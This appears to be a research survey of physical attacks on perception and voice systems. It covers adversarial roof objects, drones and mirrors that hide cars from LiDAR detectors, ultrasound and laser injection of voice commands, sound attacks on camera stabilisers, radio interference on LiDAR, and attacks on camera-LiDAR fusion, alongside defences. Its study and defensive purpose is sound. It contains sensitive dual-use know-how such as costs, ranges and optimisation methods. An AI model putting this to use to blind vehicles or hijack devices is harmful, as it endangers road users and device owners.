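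To hide a car with an object on its roof, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, minimise

$$\sum_{(y,s)}-\mathrm{IoU}(y^*,y)\,\log(1-s)\;+\;\lambda\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$$

The first sum covers every box $y$ that the detector proposes near the car with more than minimal confidence. It decreases with the detector's confidence $s$ in these boxes. $\mathrm{IoU}$, or intersection over union, measures how well a box overlaps the true one, $y^*$, so the best-placed boxes count most. The second sum penalises spikes using $\delta_i$, the distance between a vertex and the average position of its neighbours. A separate limit keeps every vertex within 70 centimetres of the object's centre along each horizontal axis and 50 centimetres vertically.

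For detectors whose gradients cannot be computed, Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best shape found so far and creates new candidates by mixing earlier ones and adding random changes. On a detector that allowed both methods, the genetic algorithm worked about as well as the gradient-based one.

### An object on the roof

The roof object hid the car in about 80% of cases on the most vulnerable detector, a version of PIXOR, which represents the scene as a grid seen from above. It succeeded in 58% of cases on PointPillars and 32% on PointRCNN, which proposes a box for every point and so gives the attacker many more boxes to suppress. A shape computed for the standard version of PIXOR hid cars from PointPillars only 8% of the time, though a shape computed for PointPillars worked on PIXOR 55% of the time.

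Tu and colleagues simulated the object rather than building it. They took recorded scans from KITTI, estimated where each car's roof was and added the object's points there. Unlike LiDAR-Adv's, their simulation kept the points behind the object, which a real object would have blocked. They counted a car as hidden if the detector's box had an IoU below 0.7 with the true box, so the detector may still have reported some "hidden" cars in slightly the wrong place.

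Ordinary rooftop loads also hid the car, an unaltered couch 23% of the time and a canoe 27%. Letting the optimisation move each vertex by up to 3 centimetres raised these rates to 69% and 60%. Part of the problem is therefore that the detector's training data contained few cars carrying anything. Training PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs lowered the main attack's success rate from 77% to 14%, even though Tu and colleagues computed a new shape for the retrained detector. The retraining did not reduce PIXOR's accuracy on ordinary scans.

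### Objects tested on real sensors

LiDAR-Adv hides the object itself, such as a box lying in the road. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 71% of 45 placements with an object 50 centimetres across. The rate fell to 51% with a 75-centimetre object, which more beams hit. Cao and colleagues then 3D-printed a shape optimised over several positions and angles, and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past it. Apollo missed the shape in all 36 frames but detected a plain box of the same size in 12 of 18. The shape clearly made a difference, but the test involved only one object on one road.

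Zhu, Miao and colleagues, in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (2021), attacked LiDAR without specially shaped objects. They looked for positions near a car where a few extra points, from any object, would stop the detector recognising the car. Their program tries many random sets of positions, keeps the set that lowers the detector's confidence most, and then selects the fewest positions needed to hide the car. The attacker needs to query the detector but not to know how it works.

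In digital tests, this hid the car from PIXOR in up to 93% of scans. More than half of the successful attacks needed at most two positions, most of them near the car's edges, where extra points distort its outline. In the physical test, Zhu and colleagues hovered two drones above a car while another car with a LiDAR approached at about 2 metres per second. Each drone added three to five points, yet PIXOR missed the car in 88.5% of 801 frames. The team had calculated the positions from earlier scans of the same car in the same surroundings, which would be harder to obtain for a car chosen at random.

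*OBJVanish* (2025) also favours several objects over one. In its simulations, changing the attributes of a single object did not produce an attack that worked across detectors, but combining objects affected most of them. Its method generates combinations of a person and objects that detectors miss, and the paper includes real-world tests.

### Distance, scan pattern and imprecise manufacture

LiDAR beams spread apart as they travel. Two neighbouring rows of beams separated by a small angle $\alpha$, in radians, are about $d\alpha$ apart at distance $d$. They also spread horizontally, so the number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of the distance. According to the specifications that Guesmi and Shafique list, the rows are about 2 degrees apart on the VLP-16 and 1 degree apart on the XT32. At 30 metres, the gaps are about 1 metre and half a metre, respectively. An object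 50 centimetres high might receive one row of points or none at that distance, so most of its computed shape would have no effect.

The car being hidden also returns fewer points when it is farther away, which helps the attacker. The drones' success rate rose from about 80% at 5 to 10 metres to nearly 100% beyond 20 metres. Tu and colleagues' roof object almost never fooled PointRCNN close to the sensor but succeeded much more often farther away. Against PIXOR, nearby cars were the easiest to hide when the detector measured how densely points filled each cell, but the hardest when it recorded only whether a cell was occupied.

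As a car moves, its LiDAR beams also strike different parts of the object in each scan. An attacker can average over positions, as Cao and colleagues did, but another LiDAR model would still sample the surface differently. Cao's team and Tu's team both designed their shapes for one sensor, the HDL-64E, so their results do not show whether a shape would work on a LiDAR with wider gaps between its beams.

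Manufacturing and placement errors were a serious problem for the roof object when Zhu and colleagues retested it digitally:

| Error | Roof object | Objects at chosen positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 82% |
| Shifted by 15 cm | 43% | 78% |
| Shifted by 20 cm | 40% | 77% |
| Shape distorted by 5 cm | 54% | 82% |
| Shape distorted by 10 cm | 48% | 82% |

The comparison favours their own attack because Tu and colleagues optimised the object for one fixed place on the roof, when they could also have averaged over placement errors. The disguised couch and canoe would probably do worse, because they depend on changes of at most 3 centimetres and the LiDAR that Zhu and colleagues used has a precision of 1.5 to 5 centimetres.

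*AE-Morpher* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) addressed the gap between the designed object and the manufactured one. It reconstructs the object itself, whereas earlier methods tried to make the point cloud more robust during optimisation. In a demonstration, the detector still detected a car carrying an ordinary ornament, but failed to detect it with a reconstructed ornament, cut by hand from cardboard for less than $29.

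### Mirrors and other reflective surfaces

A LiDAR cannot detect a surface that sends no light back to it. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, note that the sensor treats a missing echo as empty space, whether the material absorbed the light or let it through. A mirror instead sends the light somewhere else. If the beam then hits another object and returns by the same route, the LiDAR records the distance

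$$d_{measured}=d_{LM}+d_{MS}$$

where $d_{LM}$ is the distance from LiDAR to mirror and $d_{MS}$ the distance from mirror to object. It assumes that the beam travelled in a straight line, so it places a copy of the object behind the mirror.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used this effect to hide real objects and create false ones. A mirror in front of a traffic cone removed the cone from the scan at every angle they tried, and the driving software Autoware marked the space as free. An ordinary board would also have hidden the cone, but the board would have appeared as an obstacle. The LiDAR and the cone were stationary, 4 metres apart.

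To create an obstacle, they set up mirrors at a corner so that an approaching car's beams bounced back onto the car. The car then detected its own reflection as an object in its path. In the fitted model, the number of false points is proportional to

$$A^{1.25}\cos^{3.5}(\theta)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-\mu(\theta))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $A$ is the mirror's area, $\theta$ its angle, $d$ its distance from the LiDAR and $\mu(\theta)$ the distance at which that angle works best. Doubling the area multiplies the points by about 2.4. The exponential term means that the phantom fades on either side of its best distance, so a passing car encounters it only briefly.

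Autoware labelled the phantom a car with 65% confidence when the mirror area was 0.36 square metres and 74% when it was 0.60 square metres. A real car driven by Autoware at 8 km/h stopped for the phantom. The mirrors cost about $60.

Those confidence figures are not typical of the approach. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine recordings of the same attack. The detector labelled the phantom a car in only 13 of the 216 scans that contained one. But Autoware also stops for obstacles it cannot identify, and with the largest mirror, the phantom lay in or very near the car's path in 41 of 85 scans.

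In their simulations, the car stopped in all 20 drives under attack, each time for less than two seconds. When they added a following car in five further drives, it rear-ended the first car every time. The attack is weaker at higher speeds. At 30 km/h the phantom appeared in only four or five scans, and in some drives at 35 km/h in only three, too few for Autoware's tracker to do more than register it briefly.

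Pulse fingerprinting cannot reject these points because they come from the LiDAR's own pulses. CARLO, which checks for beams passing through a supposedly solid car, missed all 191 phantoms in Bouferroum and colleagues' test. Their own filter uses three properties of a reflection: the beam to a phantom must cross the mirror, nothing behind an opaque mirror can be directly visible, and the light dims because it reflects off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a fraction $\rho$ of the light, the echo has $\rho^2$ of its normal strength.

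The filter removed 96% of the phantom's points from the real recordings and wrongly deleted 483 of 22.9 million others. To confirm a phantom, it holds back points from suspicious directions for about 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 6 metres. It does not handle hidden objects or curved or moving mirrors. All nine recordings come from one sensor at one site, so the result may not hold for other sensors or sites.

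Reflective sheets can make a LiDAR detector report an object that isn't there. *MirrorDrift* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Shadow Hack, in which the sheets remove the ground's echoes and leave a gap like the shadow behind a real object. *MirrorDrift*'s own attack moves mirrors to disrupt scan matching, so that a vehicle miscalculates its position.

### Objects compared with lasers

| | Shaped object | Drones at chosen positions | Mirror | Laser spoofing |
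|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | From about $29 in cardboard | Two commercial drones | About $60 | Laser, optics and often timing and aiming equipment |
| Persistence | Until someone removes it | While the drones can hover | Until someone removes it, but each car sees the effect briefly | While the laser is aimed at the sensor |
| Visibility to people | Odd object on a roof or road | Drones above a car | Mirror by or on the road | Invisible beam, though the equipment may be visible |
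| Knowledge required | The detector, or a way to query it or a similar one | Access to query the detector, and scans of the scene | The car's route and the sensor's rough position | The sensor's timing for synchronised attacks |

An object left in place can affect every car that passes, but an attacker cannot easily use it to target just one. A laser can target one car at a chosen moment and leaves nothing behind. Timing randomisation, which made it much harder to draw a chosen shape with a laser, does not protect against objects, because they return real echoes of the LiDAR's own pulses.

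Among the object attacks, the mirror attack needs the least technical knowledge because it works without access to the detector or the sensor's timing. High-frequency removal with a laser also works without either, but the attacker has to keep the beam on a moving sensor. Researchers have done this at 60 km/h, while the drone and mirror tests on real vehicles took place at about 7 and 8 km/h, respectively.

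## What happens when an attack uses a signal the sensor was not built to measure?

In out-of-band signal injection, an attacker sends a sensor energy it was not built to measure, such as ultrasound at a microphone or radio waves at a LiDAR. The energy enters through an imperfection in the hardware, and the sensor outputs it as data that looks normal. Laser spoofing and mirrors, by contrast, mislead a LiDAR with light of the wavelength it uses.

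Most sensors are a chain of parts. A transducer turns sound, light or movement into a voltage, an amplifier makes the voltage larger, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and a converter samples the result as numbers. Each part processes whatever it receives, regardless of the source. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between out-of-range signals, which are the right kind of energy at the wrong frequency or strength, such as ultrasound at a microphone, and cross-field signals, which are a different kind of energy, such as light at a microphone.

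### How ultrasound becomes a voice command

Let $m(t)$ be the waveform of a spoken command. The attacker plays a steady tone too high for people to hear, called the carrier, and varies its strength in step with the command:

$$s(t)=\big(1+m(t)\big)\cos(\omega t)$$

If the carrier frequency $\omega$ is high enough, every frequency in $s(t)$ is ultrasonic. A perfect microphone would output a multiple of $s(t)$, and the filter would then remove it. Real microphones and amplifiers also have a small squared term in their response:

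$$s_{out}(t)=A\,s(t)+B\,s(t)^2$$

Because $\cos^2(\omega t)=\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(2\omega t)\big)$, the squared term equals

$$B\,s(t)^2=\frac{B}{2}\big(1+m(t)\big)^2+\frac{B}{2}\big(1+m(t)\big)^2\cos(2\omega t)$$

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency, so the filter removes it along with $A\,s(t)$. The first part has no carrier left in it. Expanded, it is

$$B\Big(\tfrac12+m(t)+\tfrac12 m(t)^2\Big)$$

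The middle term is a copy of the command in the audible band. The filter cannot remove this copy because it now has the same frequencies as ordinary speech. The constant term carries no sound, and $m(t)^2$ is distortion.

The squaring also limits the range. If the carrier has amplitude $a$, the copy of the command has strength $Ba^2m(t)$. Doubling the distance in open air roughly halves $a$, which cuts the copy to about a quarter of its strength, while ordinary speech would fall only by about half.

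In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) checked that real microphones behave this way. They put a 2,000-hertz tone on a 20,000-hertz carrier, and the tone appeared in the output of both types of microphone they tested. A recording of the word "Hey" sent by ultrasound differed more from the original than one played normally, scoring 7.6 against 3.1 on a measure of distortion, but voice recognition systems usually still work at scores below 8.

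### DolphinAttack and later tests

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues tried inaudible commands on 16 devices and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. The commands started calls, switched on airplane mode and changed the navigation system of an Audi.

The maximum attack distance varied from 2 to 175 centimetres, even between phones running the same assistant. Siri accepted commands from 175 centimetres on an iPhone 4s. On an iPhone 6 Plus, the ultrasound could wake Siri from 2 centimetres but could not deliver a command, so the paper's statement that all the tested hardware interpreted the commands correctly is slightly too strong. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the microphones, amplifiers and filters. Two phones of the same model gave similar results, so an attacker can prepare on a phone of the same model as the target.

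Background noise weakened the attack. On an Apple Watch, the command "turn on airplane mode" worked every time in simulated office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise. Siri was supposed to wake only for its owner's voice, but after Zhang and colleagues trained it on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 others woke it too.

In parallel work, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) reported a success rate of 100% on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. More power can extend the range, but the attacker's loudspeaker also has a squared term, so at high power it plays an audible copy of the command. Roy and others reduced this leakage by dividing the signal among many loudspeakers, which extended the range to 7.6 metres, according to *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020). By 2025, according to Xiao and colleagues, the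 longest demonstrated range was about 20 metres, though long-range equipment is harder to carry.

The obvious fix is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound, and the iPhone 6 Plus suggests this is practical. More linear amplifiers would reduce $B$, but Xiao and colleagues consider some non-linearity unavoidable. Software can also look for traces of the attack. After training on ten recordings, Zhang and colleagues' classifier correctly separated seven other attack recordings from seven ordinary ones. All 24 were of synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri", so this shows only that detection is feasible.

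The distortion term can also help reveal an attack, because squaring speech produces signals at the differences between its frequencies, some of them very low. Yan, Shin and colleagues mention a proposal to look for these traces below 50 hertz in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security* (2020). They think an attacker would find the traces hard to erase.

### Laser light on microphones

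Light can carry a command much farther than ultrasound can. Sugawara and colleagues varied a laser's brightness in step with a recorded command and aimed it at the microphone openings of smart speakers, phones and tablets. These microphones contain a thin membrane that bends under sound pressure. According to Xiao and colleagues, the light produces heat, the heat produces movement, and the microphone turns the movement into a voltage. The attack doesn't depend on a squared term because the laser's brightness follows the command.

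Sugawara and colleagues used lasers to control devices from up to 110 metres away, the longest distance they could safely test. (Xiao and colleagues incorrectly list the range as 25 metres.) The attack also worked between buildings and through closed windows. A laser no stronger than an ordinary pointer was enough for many smart-home devices, while phones and tablets needed about twelve times as much power.

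Many of the systems did not check who was speaking, so Sugawara and colleagues were able to open front doors and garages, shop at the owner's expense, and unlock and start cars linked to the owner's account. Some systems required a PIN but let the attacker keep guessing.

The attacker has to know where the microphone's opening is and have a clear line of sight to it, so moving a smart speaker away from the window helps protect it. Many devices light up after recognising their wake word. The attacker can watch these lights to see whether the attack is working, but an owner in the room may notice them too.

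### Sound on camera stabilisers

A camera stabiliser uses motion sensors to measure shaking, then shifts the lens or the picture to compensate. One of these sensors, the gyroscope, measures rotation with a tiny moving mass that resonates at a particular frequency. Sound at that frequency shakes the mass, and the gyroscope registers a rotation that is not happening.

The attack known as Poltergeist uses this false reading to make a camera blur its own pictures. Xu and colleagues trace the error through a vehicle's software: the false motion data trigger needless compensation, the compensation blurs the image, and the object detector mislabels what is in it. For a camera with focal length $f$ in pixels, a false rotation rate $\Omega$ (in radians per second) during an exposure of length $T$ smears the picture by about

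$$b\approx f\,\Omega\,T$$

With $f=1{,}000$, a false rotation of 30 degrees per second and an exposure of 1/50 second, the smear is about 10 pixels. That hardly matters for a truck close to the camera, but it can ruin the image of a distant sign only 20 pixels wide.

This gives the attacker very little control compared with a printed patch, because the sound can change the direction and length of the blur but cannot add a pattern. The attacker has to find a blur that changes the detector's output. Xiao and colleagues cite a stabiliser attack whose designers searched for such a blur with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial from the results of earlier ones and needs no gradients. They also cite work in which the distortion from a sensor attack activates a printed adversarial patch. Such a patch could stay in view for days without affecting a camera until the attacker plays the sound.

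The attacker has to know the sensor's resonant frequency, which varies between sensor models. Among the sound attacks on non-acoustic sensors that Xiao and colleagues reviewed, the longest range was 7.7 metres, and these attacks typically required an amplifier, which made the equipment less portable. Some systems also tolerate false motion data fairly well. A drone's flight controller, for example, largely ignores fast oscillations from its gyroscope. A stabiliser is more vulnerable because it is designed to respond to shaking.

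### Electromagnetic interference on LiDAR

Wires and circuit-board tracks can act as antennas, so radio waves can create voltages inside a sensor that has no radio receiver. Jin, Jiang and colleagues tested this on five commercial LiDARs in *PhantomLiDAR*.

Interference could affect the point cloud in two ways. It changed the measured distances or masked the laser echoes in the circuit that receives them. It also affected the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's temperature, voltage and motor speed. In one test, a temperature reading that should have been about 40 °C swung between −200 and 150 °C. A LiDAR that detects a fault in itself may discard its points or shut down to protect people's eyes and its hardware.

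Jin and colleagues gradually weakened the radio signal to find out which mechanism was removing points. At some frequencies, the points came back little by little, as expected from an overloaded receiver. At others, they all came back at once, which suggests that the LiDAR had left a fault state.

| Effect | LiDARs affected | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance errors | 4 of 5 | Up to about 10 cm |
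| Points removed | 5 of 5 | All points erased on two models, some on the other three |
| Shutdown | 2 of 5 | From 30 or 50 cm away; the LiDAR then needs a restart |
| False points added | Both of the 2 tested | More than 16,500 points on the VLP-16 |

The distance errors were fairly harmless. In simulation, five object detectors kept more than 92% of their average precision when every point had a random error of up to 10 centimetres.

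Removing points from a LiDAR's output is more dangerous than adding them. Four of the five LiDARs use timing randomisation and three send coded pulses, but neither feature prevented removal, because interference that overloads a circuit does not have to resemble a laser echo. Adding a chosen shape is harder. Jin and colleagues had to synchronise the radio signal with the LiDAR's scan before they could inject the outline of a pedestrian.

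The 16,500 false points injected with radio waves are more than twice the number that Sato and colleagues injected into the same model with a laser. Jin and colleagues give the laser figure as 3,000 or fewer for the rotation speed they used. Radio waves affect the sensor in nearly every direction at once, whereas a laser affects only part of the scan.

The main limitation is distance. With everything stationary, Jin and colleagues hid a car from a detector at up to 5.5 metres. They then followed a LiDAR-equipped car travelling at less than 10 km/h and hid their own car in 436 of 500 frames. From the roadside, they succeeded in 167 of 200 frames within 4 metres. These figures are averages over frames, so they do not establish how long a tracker would have lost the car. Laser attacks have worked at tens of metres and at 60 km/h, but they need careful aim, whereas the antenna could point 35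 degrees to the side at 1 metre and still hide the target.

Jin and colleagues found the weaknesses with expensive laboratory equipment, then used a $168 set-up to reproduce every effect except adding points. They did not test a commercial self-driving vehicle. The attack is black-box with respect to the detection model. However, Xiao and colleagues label electromagnetic attacks white-box with respect to the sensor, because the attacker must find out which frequencies affect it.

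Shielding, better filters and circuits that cancel noise common to two wires would all help, though they have drawbacks. These LiDARs had already passed tests for electromagnetic interference. Xiao and colleagues point out that such tests cover limited frequency ranges, and that most other sensor tests check accuracy with the signals the sensor is meant to receive.

### One description for all four attacks

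Yan and colleagues describe a sensor as a series of functions, one for each part. Part $i$ turns its input $x_i$ and some noise $n_i$ into the next part's input:

$$x_{i+1}=f_i(x_i,\,n_i)$$

An attacker adds to the noise. If $f$ is the whole chain, $x_1$ the real sound, light or movement and $\mathbf{n}$ the list of ordinary noise terms, the output under attack is

$$y=f(x_1,\;\mathbf{n}+\mathbf{a}'),\qquad a'_i=h_i(a_i)$$

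Here $a_i$ is the physical signal the attacker sends to part $i$, and $h_i$ is the unintended path that turns this signal into a voltage or movement inside the sensor. For PhantomLiDAR, $h_i$ is a wire acting as an antenna. For Light Commands, it is the heating of the microphone.

Every attack in this model begins with an injection step, which gets the signal in. Many also need shaping steps, which turn it into plausible data. The squared term in a microphone is one shaping step. Another is aliasing, which occurs when a converter samples too slowly for the signal it receives. At $F_s$ samples a second, a frequency $f$ looks the same as

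$$\lvert f-kF_s\rvert$$

where $k$ is the whole number nearest to $f/F_s$. If a 33,000-hertz tone gets past the filter and the converter takes 16,000 samples a second, the recording contains a 1,000-hertz tone. Jin and colleagues use aliasing to explain why a tiny change in radio frequency produced a completely different pattern of distance errors.

Writing attacks as sequences of steps reveals similarities between sensors. In 2013, Foo Kune and others injected speech into a microphone circuit with radio waves, which the amplifier's non-linearity turned into audible frequencies. In hindsight, as Yan and colleagues point out, replacing the radio waves with ultrasound gives the attack that Zhang and colleagues demonstrated four years later. Yan and colleagues also predicted a sound attack on magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and Xiao and colleagues still listed that attack as unexplored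 in 2025. A defender can stop an attack by blocking any one step in its sequence.

Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019), in *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*, use only two functions. One describes how the attacker's signal gets into the circuit, and the other describes what the converter does to it. A manufacturer could measure the second once for each type of converter, while the first changes with the layout of every circuit board. They also define three levels of success:

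- In existential injection, the attacker disturbs the reading by more than noise and rounding would.
- In selective injection, the attacker produces one particular waveform.
- In universal injection, the attacker can produce any waveform.

PhantomLiDAR's random distance errors are analogous to existential injection, and its pedestrian outline is analogous to selective injection. A voice command also needs only selective injection, so a microphone can be unsafe even when an attacker has far from full control over its output.

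The models differ on which attacks they cover. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, exclude attacks that relay a LiDAR's own pulses, because the relayed pulses are meant to arrive before the real echo rather than exploit a hardware flaw. Yan and colleagues include laser attacks on LiDAR because these also put a malicious signal into the sensor's circuits. Both exclude attacks that change the thing being measured, such as heating a thermometer.

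### Attacks on the model or faults in the sensor?

Some researchers separate these attacks from adversarial attacks on models. Xiao and colleagues exclude physical adversarial examples from their review because those examples do not exploit weaknesses in sensors. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts attacks on speech recognition by the part they exploit. It places ultrasound and lasers under sensor processing, and adversarial examples under the acoustic model, which maps audio to letters or speech sounds.

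In DolphinAttack, the recording contains the command and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. A better recogniser would transcribe it at least as well, so the fix has to be in the microphone or in a check on who is speaking.

But Xiao and colleagues also give an argument for the opposite view. Simply disturbing a sensor often has little effect on the model that reads it, because models can tolerate a good deal of noise. Attackers have therefore begun to optimise the physical signal against the model, following its gradient where they can, as they do for a printed patch. In the formula $x_{adv}=x+R(M(\delta),c)$, the hardware's imperfection is then part of $R$, the step in which the sensor turns the attacker's signal into numbers. The broad definition by Gilmer and colleagues, any input deliberately designed to make a model err, also covers inputs that arrive through a faulty circuit.

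An error is purely a sensor fault if no model could have avoided it with the same data. For example, if a LiDAR has lost every point on a car, no LiDAR-only detector can find the car. If a stabiliser has blurred a stop sign that a person could still recognise, the detector is partly at fault. Poltergeist is therefore both a sensor fault and an attack on a model, while DolphinAttack and Light Commands are much closer to pure sensor faults. All of them belong in a classification of physical attacks because in each case software acts on something the attacker put into the data.

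### The signal sent and the modality attacked

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Part that responds | Data the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | Ultrasound | Microphone and amplifier | Speech |
| Light Commands | Laser light | Microphone membrane | Speech |
| Poltergeist | Sound | Gyroscope in the stabiliser | Images |
| *PhantomLiDAR* | Radio waves | Receiver circuit, monitoring sensors | Point clouds |

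Sorting these attacks by target modality puts Light Commands beside DolphinAttack, which also lets a stranger give orders to a voice assistant. For someone assessing the damage, this grouping makes more sense than sorting by the energy sent, which would put Light Commands beside laser spoofing of LiDAR. Checking the speaker's identity could help against both voice assistant attacks.

Someone designing a shield needs to know what kind of energy an attack uses, because an opaque cover that lets sound through would stop the laser but might not stop ultrasound. The modality-by-route grid records both attacks as out-of-band but omits the kind of energy, so a full description has to include it.

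Poltergeist belongs under images because the detector takes images as input, but the attack signal acts on a gyroscope, and the camera's light sensor works normally throughout. A manufacturer that tested only the light sensor and the detector would miss the attack.

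## Does combining several sensors stop an attack on one of them?

Sensor fusion stops some attacks on a single sensor, mainly those whose false data disagree with the other sensors' data. It is much less effective against an attacker who has planned for the data to be compared, and some fused models have weaknesses that single-sensor models lack. According to Khan and colleagues, 16 of their 48 driving studies propose fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they studied.

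### How software combines sensors

Early fusion joins the sensors' data or features before anything has been detected. For a camera image $I$ and a point cloud $PC$, Khan and colleagues write the joined features as

$$F=\big[\phi_{img}(I)\,;\;\phi_{pc}(T\cdot PC)\big]$$

$T$ is the calibration that maps each LiDAR point to its place in the image. The two functions $\phi$ extract features, and the semicolon denotes their concatenation. A single network then detects objects from the combined features, so no part of the system detects objects from the LiDAR data alone.

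Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and matches the results. The software projects a LiDAR box $b_L$ onto the picture and treats it as the same object as a camera box $b_C$ if the two overlap by more than a threshold:

$$\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{Proj}(b_L),\,b_C\big)>\tau$$

Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI match detections with fixed rules, which are easier to debug than a network and let engineers add safety rules. Other systems fall between the two designs. In some, the camera's detections determine which LiDAR points a second network examines. The names for these designs also vary. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* uses "early" only for fusion of raw data and simple features, and "mid-level" for fusion of more processed features.

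### The argument for fusion as a defence

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenges the usual argument for combining sensors as a defence. According to that argument, as long as one sensor is free of interference, some fusion algorithm could rely on it and reach the right answer, so an attacker would have to fool every sensor at once, and consistently.

The difficulty is that the algorithm must know which sensor to believe. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera detector with probability $p_C$ and the LiDAR detector with probability $p_L$, independently. If the car reacts to anything that either detector reports, then

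$$P(\text{hide a real object})=p_C\,p_L,\qquad P(\text{create a false one})=1-(1-p_C)(1-p_L)$$

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of fooling each of two detectors, and the car reacts when either one reports an object, hiding an object succeeds 25% of the time and creating a false one succeeds 75% of the time. If the car reacts only when the detectors agree, the two figures swap. With two sensors, a simple rule that protects against one kind of attack makes the other easier. The independence assumption fails if the attacker designs one object to affect both sensors.

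### Attacks that fusion did stop

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack in which a laser adds a sparse copy of a partly hidden car to the road ahead. It generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fused detectors they tested it on. These detectors ignored the false car because it had no counterpart in the camera image. The fourth, EPNet, was still vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

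Fusion also helped against an object on a car's roof. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, optimised the object's shape and colours so that one design would hide any car that carried it. They added the object to recorded pictures and LiDAR scans by computer and never built it. The table gives the share of cases in which it hid the car or created a false one, on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger collection of driving recordings:

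| Detector and object | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only, object optimised for LiDAR | 33% | 33% |
| Fused, random object | 8% | 9% |
| Fused, object optimised for LiDAR | 10% | 15% |
| Fused, object optimised for the camera | 28% | 50% |
| Fused, object optimised for both | 35% | 50% |

On KITTI, the object optimised for LiDAR worked little better than a random one against the fused detector. But when the attacker optimised for the camera as well, the fused detector did no better than the LiDAR-only one on KITTI and clearly worse on XENITH. Adding a camera weakened the LiDAR attack but also gave the attacker an easier sensor to attack.

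### Points placed where the camera already sees a car

A single camera does not measure distance, so a box drawn around a car in the picture could fit a car at any distance in that direction. The possible positions form a pyramid with its tip at the camera. Hallyburton and colleagues fire false LiDAR points into this pyramid, in front of a real car or behind it. They call this the frustum attack, because a frustum is a pyramid with its tip cut off. The false points land inside the real car's box when projected onto the picture, so the camera and LiDAR data appear consistent. The attacker has to know roughly where the car is but doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

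The simulations covered more than 75 million cases on seven detectors, three LiDAR-only and four fused, using 2 to 200 false points. Nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away had at least one combination of point count and distance that produced a false object. This count favours the attacker, who on the road would have to choose the combination beforehand. At the best distance, fewer than 20 points were enough on average for nearly all the detectors. A random cluster of points worked about as well as the outline of a real car.

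In one example, the real car was 25 metres away and returned 238 points. The attack added 20 points about 7 metres behind it, and the fused detector Frustum-PointNet reported a car at the false position and none at the real one. That detector allows only one object per pyramid, so a false detection can replace the real one. CARLO, which checks for beams that pass through a supposedly solid car, missed 92–100% of the successful attacks, depending on the detector, because few beams reach the space behind a real car and so few can pass through the false one.

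A tracker did not stop the attack either. Hallyburton and colleagues gave a Kalman filter ten false detections over two seconds, moving steadily towards the victim. Eight passed the filter's consistency check, and the resulting track predicted a collision in just over a second. In a motorway scene, five false positions over one second made the car in front seem to accelerate away, which could cause adaptive cruise control to close the gap.

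There is much less evidence from physical tests. The team used a real laser to place clusters of points at chosen distances behind a car, but neither the laser nor the LiDAR was moving. They also tested Apollo, which combines camera and LiDAR, by adding the points to data recorded in a simulator. They ran Apollo on the altered recording and replayed its commands, and the simulated car braked hard unnecessarily. Sato and colleagues have since kept a laser on a LiDAR moving at 60 km/h, so aiming is less of an obstacle than it was in 2021. But the frustum attack also requires control over the points' distance, which timing randomisation should make much harder on newer LiDARs.

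### One object hidden from both sensors

To fool both sensors with one object, Cao and colleagues altered its shape, which affects the picture as well as the LiDAR scan. Starting from an ordinary object $S$, they look for an altered version $S^a$ that minimises, in essence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[C_L(t(S^a))+C_C(t(S^a))\big]+\lambda\,L_r(S^a,S)$$

$C_L$ and $C_C$ are the LiDAR and camera detectors' confidence that the object is there, and $t$ is a random shift or rotation. The term $L_r$ keeps the surface smooth enough to print and stops the object from sinking into the road. No corner of the mesh may move more than 2 centimetres along any axis. The program renders each candidate into both the picture and the point cloud, so both show the same shape. If neither detector reports the object, no rule for matching their detections can recover it.

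The tests used a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, each placed in 100 recorded KITTI scenes and 7 metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 25 mph. In the unaltered scenes, the detectors found every object. Both detectors missed the altered cone and bench in all 100 scenes, and the toy car in 91 to 97, depending on the pair of detectors. Random changes of similar size hid the cone in only 8 scenes. In an online survey, 105 people generally found that the altered cone looked as innocent as a normal one.

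These were white-box attacks. An object made for one pair of detectors worked on another pair about 75% of the time. However, the four pairs came from only two LiDAR and two camera detectors, so most transfers were to a pair that included one detector the attacker had optimised against.

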